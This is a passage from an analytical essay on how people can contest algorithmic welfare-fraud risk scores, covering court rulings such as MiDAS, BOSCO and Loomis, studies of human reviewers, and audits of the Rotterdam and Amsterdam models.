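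The agency can measure disagreement among models no matter how many inputs they have, but Ms Kerr would need its data to do the same. Evidence that overrules the model depends least on the model's size, because her brother's lease shows where he lives whether the agency used three facts or 3,000. But a model that uses 3,000 facts may already include his foreign address, and an official who then lowered the probability again because of the lease would count the same fact twice. Somebody on her side therefore needs to know which facts the model used, even if nobody can follow how it combined them.

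### What people ask for when a model flags them

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) starts from what people want to know, whereas the methods above start from what a model can reveal. The team, led from Delft University of Technology, interviewed 21 people who had experience renting out their homes for short stays, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each participant read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of renting out their home illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and mentioned that it used AI. They then saw an information sheet about the system, based on a model that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use.

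All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet gave a score for each input, much as LIME does, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report against them was anonymous. The scores did not satisfy the participants because they gave them no clear way to resolve the matter. One participant said, "Don't give me these numbers," and asked for the concrete reason instead.

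What participants wanted to challenge depended on the situation they imagined. Those who pictured themselves with a licence only had to show it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined they had never let the home, because that is hard to prove. Ms Kerr has the same problem when she has to show that nobody lives with her. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked because they did not see how they could use the information. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development.

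The reactions were hypothetical, and a few participants said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 16 had their rental property in the Netherlands or Spain. A claimant who has just lost her income may react differently. But if highly educated people could do little with a list of scores, most claimants are unlikely to do better.

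Many participants thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. Yurrita and colleagues also found wide support for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. Participants thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible for a group, and some suggested basing the challenge on repeated errors. A group could give Ms Kerr evidence that no explanation of her own score contains. If 20 single parents with cars registered at their mothers' addresses could all show that they had no partner, the agency would have reason to doubt the indicator as well as the 20 flags.

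## Challenging an unexplained model in court

Suppose the agency cuts Ms Kerr's benefit, she appeals, and the agency's main evidence is that the model flagged her. Only the agency can examine the model. Courts have two principles for dealing with this imbalance, both much older than risk models.

Equality of arms is the fair-trial principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case. It protects Ms Kerr from being at a substantial disadvantage to the agency, though it does not entitle her to as many lawyers. In Korošec v Slovenia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights applied the principle to a man claiming a disability allowance. The Slovenian courts had relied on medical opinions from commissions that belonged to the institute refusing his claim, and had declined to appoint an independent expert. The human rights court held that this was unfair. A score from the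 agency's own model raises a similar problem, because the agency produced it and Ms Kerr cannot test it.

The duty to give reasons requires an authority to say why it reached a decision, so that the person affected can judge whether to appeal and a court can review the decision. Like Article 86 of the AI Act, the duty covers the model only if the model was one of the reasons for the decision.

### Dutch rulings on nitrogen and house prices

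In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State heard a challenge by environmentalists to permits for livestock farms near protected nature reserves. Officials had used AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm will deposit on a reserve. The challengers could see the results but could not fully check the choices, data and assumptions that produced them. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had overlooked this part of the case.

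The court warned that such software could become a "black box" and leave the two sides on an unequal footing. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked, so that others could assess them or hire someone to do so. This gave the challengers the means to contest the calculations. They won the wider dispute two years later on a different ground, that the government was allowing pollution in advance based on conservation benefits that were still uncertain.

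In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the property valuations that municipalities use for local taxes. A homeowner could see the value a model had calculated for her house, but not how. The court held that if she wants to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it, the municipality must make them clear enough for her to do so, even if she has not first shown that the value is wrong.

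Valuation models are an easy case for such a rule. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, an official at the body that supervises valuations said that almost all municipalities use tools from five companies, and that the tools use clear statistical methods. Even so, *Van black box naar glass box* (Kastelein, 2023) looks for ways to make the valuations easier to understand. A homeowner can also ignore the model and hire her own valuer, much as Ms Kerr can ignore her score and produce her brother's lease.

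If Ms Kerr lived in the Netherlands, these rulings would support a request for the points table and the assumptions behind it. The request might still be refused, because disclosing a fraud model could help people evade it, a concern that does not arise with house prices. The court in the SyRI case refused to make the State release its risk models.

### Passenger data and self-learning systems

In the EU, airlines send passenger records to national units, which search them for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units compare the records with databases of wanted people and with criteria they keep secret from passengers. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU considered a Belgian human rights group's challenge to this system.

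EU law requires the units to use "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Its second reason, which could apply more widely, was that passengers may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, because they cannot show that the result was discriminatory.

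A benefit agency could reply that its model has not changed since it was trained. This would answer the first reason but not the second, since a fixed model made of hundreds of decision trees can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning.

The CJEU also held that the authority can keep the criteria secret before a passenger goes to court, provided she understands how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where there is a threat to State security. If courts applied this rule to benefits, Ms Kerr could see the points table at her appeal, because the use of her water bill does not raise a State security concern.

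The criteria must also take account of circumstances that suggest innocence as well as those that suggest guilt, a requirement that would help Ms Kerr before any appeal. Her points table fails this test because every entry can only add to her total.

The CJEU upheld the law that the human rights group had challenged, but read it narrowly, which limited how every unit in the EU may search passenger records. Because the law covers only passenger data, a claimant in another kind of case would have to argue that the same limits follow from the general right to an effective remedy.

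### Houston's teachers and a Wisconsin prisoner

Houston's school district rated its teachers with SAS software that compared pupils' test results with their expected progress. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its code, equations and decision rules as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. According to the legal research service Midpage, the district did not verify or audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them.

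The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed one of its claims to go to trial. In that claim, the union argued that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because they could not check whether their scores were correct. The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use at all. He also thought that SAS did not have to reveal its secrets, and that if a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is for the public body to stop using it.

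The district settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers therefore gained protection from the scores without learning how SAS calculated them or whether any were wrong.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less sympathetic a year earlier, in State v Loomis (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The company would not disclose how it weighted the inputs. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the facts about him that went into the scores, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports to judges to include written warnings about the tool's secrecy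 and other limits, which may have helped later defendants.

Checking the inputs could have let Loomis show that a report listed an arrest that never happened, but not that the tool gave too much weight to one that did. The court's other reason may explain more of the difference between the cases, since the Houston district could dismiss a teacher for her score, whereas Loomis's score was one consideration among several. Ms Kerr's case would resemble Houston's if the agency relied on the flag alone. It would be more like Loomis's if an official also cited the two toothbrushes in her flat, even if the official would never have cut her benefit for that reason alone.

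### Spain's BOSCO ruling on source code

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides whether people on low incomes and other vulnerable customers get a discount on their electricity. A supplier enters the household's details and has to follow BOSCO's result. If BOSCO finds that somebody does not qualify, it gives no reasons.

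Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public bodies, said it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require. Spain's transparency council granted Civio access to the technical specification and the test results but not the code. The government argued that copyright covered the code and that releasing it would help hackers reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was a victim of domestic violence.

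The Tribunal Supremo held that an explanation of how BOSCO was supposed to work was not enough, because only the code could show whether its instructions matched the law. Spanish authorities must give reasons for their decisions, including automated ones, and the reasons for BOSCO's decisions were in its code.

The court accepted that the government owned the copyright but gave it little weight, since the State had created the program to carry out a public duty and was not selling it. The government's experts had said that disclosing any program makes its security weaknesses more serious. The court replied that if this general risk were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever see a public body's code. It added that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses in time to fix them.

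Civio gained access to the code almost seven years after complaining to the transparency council. The judgment did not give any household a discount, but an error in the code could affect every household in the same position, so finding one could help many people.

The ruling would be less useful against Ms Kerr's risk model. BOSCO applies conditions set out in legislation, so a programmer and a lawyer can compare its code with the legislation. No legislation sets how many points a man's post is worth. If a computer learned the points from past cases, the code might show little more than the learning method, and Ms Kerr would also need the weights and the training data.

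*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) builds on the judgment and argues that public algorithms should be as open as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. The Supreme Court did not go that far, and described BOSCO as a tool for applying the rules. It also left room for secrecy in fraud cases. A lower court had mentioned an exemption for inspection and enforcement, and the Supreme Court dismissed it only because the lower court had not explained why the exemption applied. If a fraud agency could explain the harm disclosure would cause, a court would at least consider its argument.

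### Whether evidence wins cases

Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers obtained at least some evidence about the system in 109 of those 120, and succeeded in 101. Only one of the other 11 challenges succeeded, after California gave way to public and political pressure over unemployment claimants it had locked out of their accounts. Stewart lists having an explanation but no evidence as one of five points of failure. Four of the challengers without evidence had received detailed explanations, and all four lost.

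As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that obtaining evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, challengers may drop a case when the evidence reveals nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

Selection could produce a large gap in win rates between people who get access to evidence and people who don't, even if access made no difference. Suppose 100 people have strong cases and win 90 per cent of the time, while 100 have weak cases and win 10 per cent of the time. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, people with access will win 82 per cent of the time and people without it 18 per cent.

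| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence obtained | 90 | 10 | 82 of 100 |
| No evidence obtained | 10 | 90 | 18 of 100 |

The way the cases were coded adds further doubt. Stewart classified every case alone, and on rechecking 50 of them two weeks later, gave the same answer about access for 47. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have disagreed. For example, the database lists SyRI as a case with full access, although the State never disclosed the model. It lists Loomis as having no access, although he had seen his scores, which counts as partial access under the paper's definitions. Correcting these two entries would double the success rate of challenges brought without evidence, from 9 to 18 per cent. The paper also describes three defeats as cases with evidence, while its appendix lists them as cases without it.

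Many of the 168 cases were audits, enforcement actions by regulators or other reviews, such as Amazon's internal review of its own hiring tool, rather than lawsuits by individuals. Government bodies obtained evidence in all 34 of their completed cases, but they often have powers to demand it that a benefit claimant lacks.

### Keeping a fraud model secret during an appeal

The State argues that disclosure would help fraudsters. This is a weaker argument against disclosure in court than against publication, because a judge can control who sees the material. The Tribunal Supremo suggested that Civio could sign an undertaking not to share BOSCO's code or use it for anything else.

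A model's error rates are some of the most useful evidence, and an agency could release them while keeping its indicators secret. Learning that three in four of the model's flags are wrong, or that 2 per cent of its links join the wrong people, would not help a fraudster evade it. If the agency refuses to release these figures, or has never measured them, a court has good reason to give the flag little weight.

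To protect the remaining details, a Dutch authority can ask an administrative court to read a document without showing it to the other side. If the court agrees that the document should stay secret, it generally needs the other side's consent to take it into account. Ms Kerr would then have to choose between letting the judge rely on a document she cannot answer and preventing the judge from using one that might help her. Without her input, a judge reading the points table might not notice that low water use and a second adult's post support opposite conclusions. De Poorter and Goossens, in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, think thorough review by judges is essential when algorithms take over from officials, but it is hard for a judge to review a decision thoroughly after hearing only one side.

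In some national security cases, Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates. They see the secret evidence and argue for the person who cannot see it, but they generally cannot discuss it with that person. A special advocate could criticise the cut-off without Ms Kerr's help but could not ask her who receives the post. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that a person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. By that standard, the agency would have to tell Ms Kerr about the water reading, the car and the post, and could keep only the points and the cut-off secret.

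This division would make sense because she knows the facts about her household and a specialist is better placed to judge the weights. However, a special advocate could easily cost more than the benefit in dispute. Parliament would probably also have to change the law, since the general power to hold secret hearings in civil cases covers only national security.

A court-appointed expert would be more practical for a model used to make decisions about thousands of people. The expert could examine the model in confidence, run it on corrected records and report how often it is wrong, as the expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case might have done with the firm's scores. Later courts could use the same report, which would spread the cost. Both sides would need the chance to question the expert, because a judge who cannot follow the model may be tempted to accept whatever the expert says.

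If the agency won't let anybody test the model, the simplest solution is for the court to ignore the flag and decide whether the other evidence shows that a partner lives with Ms Kerr. The agency can then keep the model secret, and she has to answer only evidence she can see. This is close to the remedy the Houston judge favoured, but it works only if the agency has the burden of proof.

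## Whether human reviewers catch wrong flags

Agencies often answer criticism of a risk model by saying that a person makes the final decision. Udbetaling Danmark says this about its models, and analysts checked SyRI's hits before the minister sent out any risk reports. If reviewers reliably catch wrong flags, Ms Kerr has much less need to inspect the model.

### What a reviewer needs

The official who reviews Ms Kerr's flag needs to see the records behind it as well as the score, because the score doesn't show that the water readings and the post conflict. The official also needs facts the model didn't have, such as the brother's lease. Without those facts, the official can at best weigh the same three records more sensibly than the model did.

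Getting new facts takes time. The medium cut-off in the earlier example flagged 65,000 people. If each official works 1,600 hours a year, seven officials could spend ten minutes on every file within a year. Spending two hours on each would take about 80 officials.

The official must also have the authority to close the case and must not be worse off for using it. If a manager has to approve every rejected flag but not accepted ones, accepting a flag is less work. It may also be safer for the official, because an auditor could later find that a cleared claimant was cheating, while a wrongly accused claimant may pay without objecting.

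Reviewers can clear most of the wrong flags and still leave a list that is mostly wrong. Of the 65,000 flags, 49,000 were wrong. If officials cleared 60 per cent of the wrong flags and mistakenly cleared 10 per cent of the correct ones, 19,600 eligible people and 14,400 ineligible people would remain on the list. For nine in ten of the remaining flags to be correct, officials would have to clear about 97 per cent of the wrong ones.

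### How people treat a computer's advice

Experiments with officials give less support than one might expect to the common worry that reviewers will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EU's AI Act names this bias and requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, then 904, then 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but this doesn't show that they resisted bad advice from either.

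In the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of who had made the prediction. The researchers call this different problem selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just become a major story, had made them more alert to discrimination.

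In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. An official who already doubts single mothers might therefore find Ms Kerr's flag convincing, while a colleague might dismiss it without knowing any more about her household.

In a larger study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals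 earned more if they chose well. One group decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory and neutral models equally often, but not closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The discriminatory model still affected their decisions. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the neutral model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

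The participants who used the discriminatory model saw only the facts the model had used, so they had no other information about an applicant. A benefit official can get more information by telephone. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer. They wanted guidance on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Fraud officials need the same feedback, because otherwise they never learn which of the people they accused were honest.

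### When explanations help reviewers

In the Joint Research Centre's study, everyone who had a model's advice also saw a LIME explanation of it, so the study cannot show whether explaining a model's output helps reviewers. Selten and colleagues compared officers with and without explanations and found no effect on their trust in the recommendations.

In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

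In a 2024 study by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, participants reviewed a model's guesses about people's occupations, which were based on short biographies. Explanations did not help participants tell correct guesses from mistakes. They overrode stereotyped guesses when the explanation highlighted words clearly linked to gender, but accepted such guesses when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job. An official might likewise object to a flag based on Ms Kerr's street but accept one based on her water use, even though her water use may be no better as evidence.

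Julian Senoner and colleagues had better results in 2024 with factory workers looking for faulty products and radiologists looking for lung lesions. Some saw only the model's output, while others also saw a heatmap marking the part of the image it was based on. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. A worker could look at the marked spot and see whether anything was wrong with it. An official who sees only a score of 5 points for "second adult's post" has nothing like that to check. If the official could also see the name on the letters, they could at least ask who he is.

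Reviewers have also caught a model's mistakes in their ordinary work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports to a child-welfare hotline, and a fault made it show some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could look up the family's records themselves, and they knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use.

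### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's MiDAS system, which went live in October 2013, made many fraud findings without human involvement and others with some human involvement. The state later re-examined both kinds.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' reports and claimants' statements. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it could spread wages evenly over a period, as Robodebt did, in this case a quarter. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the same court describes what happened after MiDAS found a discrepancy. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and she had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If she did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately misled the state. Some answers led to the same result, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. The penalty could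 be four times the overpayment, and the state could collect it from her tax refunds and wages.

A human examiner opened Patti Jo Cahoo's case in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits had ended, because a former employer said she had quit. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not respond. A year later the state found that she had committed fraud, and it demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that the notices were in her account and that she had stopped reading them, but this does little to show that she was dishonest.

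In August 2017 the state published its review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It had reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The more familiar figure of 93 per cent, which Gilman repeats, comes from an earlier Associated Press (2017) report, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases.

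Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalty depended on intent, and MiDAS was least reliable on this question because it had no way of establishing intent.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but the comparison is rough. The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, so those cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it excluded cases where an investigator rejected the flag. Investigators may have caught many mistakes this way.

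It is also unclear what counted as human involvement. Staff could decide a case using the same "logic trees" as the computer, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied. In Kristen Mendyk's case, a witness for the state said that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the system's log listed them under "batch", its label for automatic steps, and showed that the stages were completed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

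The reasons for the reversals show what the investigators had missed. By May 2017 the state had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why:

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The state had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
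| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information reached the file after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

An investigator who checked the averaging calculation would have found the arithmetic correct. To tell whether the person had worked while claiming, the investigator needed a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer, which the state said employers often did not supply. The state reversed these findings when it had no breakdown, so some of the claimants it cleared may have been guilty.

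Staff also had reasons not to disagree with the computer. A consultancy, CSG, had advised the state to reverse a "culture where staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". It wanted examiners to review the system's recommendations, but to get a manager's approval whenever they decided against one. Employees nevertheless told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off the automated findings in August 2015 as a result, according to the District Court's later ruling on summary judgment.

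### The lawsuits over MiDAS

Claimants sued in federal and state courts. Michigan settled one federal case by agreeing to suspend collection and review its findings. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

Grant Bauserman's case went to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the state told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the state took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it considered the information he had submitted, found that he had been eligible, and returned the money. He had a right to human review and the evidence to win, but no official acted on that evidence for nine months.

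The court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people had joined the case.

Cahoo and three others did less well in federal court, where an appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023) that two supervisors were immune from their claims. The claimants had received notices and had 30 days to protest before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

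### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

In a 2022 paper, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and their suppliers blame the official who approved the result when a system goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

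In the MiDAS cases, both the state and its contractors cited human involvement in their defense. Two contractors argued that the claimants in the Cahoo case had suffered no injury because the computer had not decided their claims alone. The District Court rejected this because the logic trees required a finding of fraud whether or not a person was involved. In another case, the state argued that the dispute was over because employees now made all the decisions. According to Metro Times, the claimants' lawyer replied that the employees were still following many of the same abusive standards. European law creates a similar incentive to involve a person, because the GDPR's protections against automated decisions can stop applying once an official takes part.

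The Allegheny County study is the best reply to Green's first claim because it shows that reviewers can notice errors when they have their own information. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, values oversight for more than catching errors, and also treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Ms Kerr may reasonably want to explain her household to a person, but a sympathetic official who has to follow a logic tree can do little for her.

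Green's alternative can fail too. A senior Michigan official who was also a lawyer advised against using the logic trees to find fraud, but he testified that his advice was ignored, according to the District Court. An institution that ignores its own lawyer may also write a persuasive justification for its algorithm. Public review would at least have let outsiders object before the first letters went out.

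Green is right that the agency should have to show that its reviewers make a difference. A simple check is to compare how often reviewers reject flags with how often flags are wrong. If three in four flags are wrong and reviewers reject only one in 20, most of the flags they approve are wrong. A high rejection rate is not enough, because reviewers could be rejecting correct flags.

### Re-reading the flag or gathering fresh evidence

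If an official reads the three records behind Ms Kerr's flag and agrees with the model, the agency has no more evidence than before. If a quarter of people with flags like hers have an undeclared partner, the probability that she has one is still about 25 per cent. The official may spot a mistake in the reasoning, but cannot learn from the same records who receives the post.

Suppose home visits find signs of a partner in 80 per cent of households that have one and 5 per cent of those that don't. If the official finds such signs at Ms Kerr's flat, the probability that she has a partner living there rises from 25 to 84 per cent, and if not, it falls to 7 per cent. Cheaper enquiries can also correct wrong flags. HMRC restored thousands of Child Benefit payments after checking employment records, which were not in the travel data.

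The calculation for the visit assumes that the official would see the same things without knowing about the flag. But an official who expects to find a partner may treat a man's coat in the hall as proof of one, even if it belongs to a brother. If this made 20 per cent of households without a partner look as if they had one, signs of a partner would raise the probability to only 57 per cent. The agency could reduce this risk by sending an official who knows which question to answer but not the model's result.

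## Auditing the whole system

An official who visits Ms Kerr's flat may correct her flag, but no one can tell from her file whether the model flags single parents too often, or whether it finds more ineligible people than picking names at random would. An auditor can find out by comparing thousands of flags with what investigators later found. The answer depends on which error the auditor measures and whom she compares the flagged people with.

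### Four ways to compare groups

The figures below describe the first version of Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. They come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
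| Flag rate | Flags as a share of the whole group | 35% | 53% |
| Precision | Correct flags as a share of all flags | 60% | 67% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |

Three of the four measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, a model cannot treat them equally on every measure. Let b be the share of a group who are ineligible, t the share of those whom the model catches, and p its precision. Correct flags then make up bt of the group, and there are (1 − p)/p wrong flags for each correct one, so:

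false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × t

Suppose the model flags 80 per cent of the ineligible people in each of two groups, and half its flags in each group are correct. If 5 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second are ineligible, the model wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of eligible people in the first group and 0.8 per cent in the second.

The formula rules out having precision, catch rates and false positive rates all equal across groups, unless the model never flags an eligible person. Better data could still narrow several gaps at once, so the formula does not support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that narrowing the gap on one measure always widens it on another.

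An auditor therefore has to choose a measure that suits the purpose. Ms Kerr knows she is eligible, so the false positive rate best describes her risk of a wrong flag. The official reviewing her case doesn't know whether she is eligible, so the official needs the precision. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### Why the comparison needs a random sample

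Most agencies know whether people are eligible only if they have investigated them. An auditor can use the outcomes of flagged cases to calculate the model's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct, but not how many ineligible people it missed or how common ineligibility is. Without knowing how common ineligibility is, she cannot tell whether the model does better than selecting claimants at random. If 10 per cent of its flags are correct, it is no better than chance when 10 per cent of all claimants are ineligible, but ten times better when 1 per cent are.

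Investigating a random sample of claimants supplies both figures. A random sample matters most when the model was trained on past investigations, because those files describe people whom officials already suspected. Testing the model on them can only show whether its results match the officials' judgments.

The investigators must also treat everyone in the sample alike. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people in each of two groups, and officials record 500 in each as ineligible. In the first group, 100 of those 500 were eligible but could not find their papers in time. An auditor who trusts the records finds 50 per cent precision in both groups, although the true figure for the first is 40 per cent. Random sampling would not remove this error if the same officials applied the same standard of proof, so an audit needs fresh, thorough checks by people who don't know whom the model flagged.

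An audit needs extra cases from small groups. If 2 per cent of claimants are ineligible, a random sample of 1,000 claimants will contain about 20 ineligible people. A group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants will contribute about 50 people to that sample, of whom perhaps one will be ineligible. The auditor can sample such a group more heavily and adjust for this in the totals.

Random checks burden some people with an enquiry when there are no grounds to suspect them, but Britain already accepts this. The DWP checks random samples of claims every year to estimate fraud and error. It estimated that Universal Credit overpayments were 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). An auditor could run a risk model on the sampled claims and see which of the errors the checks had found it would have caught.

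### Rotterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before. The model was trained on past investigations in which the label "fraud" also covered honest mistakes.

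Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting hold of this system, and published their findings with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The city gave them the code and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but sent a web file with charts of each input. The file's source code accidentally contained the real records, without names.

The journalists had the data and the model, so they could run two tests on each input. For sex, they first compared the scores that men and women actually received. They then made two copies of the data, one with everybody recorded as a man and one with everybody recorded as a woman, and scored both. The first test can pick up differences that come from something else, such as the women in the data being younger. The second isolates the effect of the input, but it misses proxies, because changing a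 person's recorded sex doesn't change the other facts that tend to go with being a man or a woman.

They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people who shared a home, people short of money and people with addictions. Some language inputs also raised scores, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. However, Lighthouse Reports had no figures on the model's accuracy for each group, so it could not show whether high scores were wrong more often for these groups. The training data also did not represent the city's welfare recipients as a whole.

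The evidence on overall accuracy is perhaps more damaging. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If 20 in every 100 randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, about 30 in every 100 chosen by the model would have done so. That improvement is a weak reason to process 315 facts about each person.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the journalists published. The city paused it in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to the WIRED article on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city told the journalists that it never used that script, but that similar internal checks had found bias the city could not remove.

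### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. It wanted Smart Check to investigate fewer applicants than its caseworkers did, find more invalid applications among them, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The model used a type of formula that people can read, and its 15 inputs did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

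The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

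To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared on the test data. But the correction also made the model less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged.

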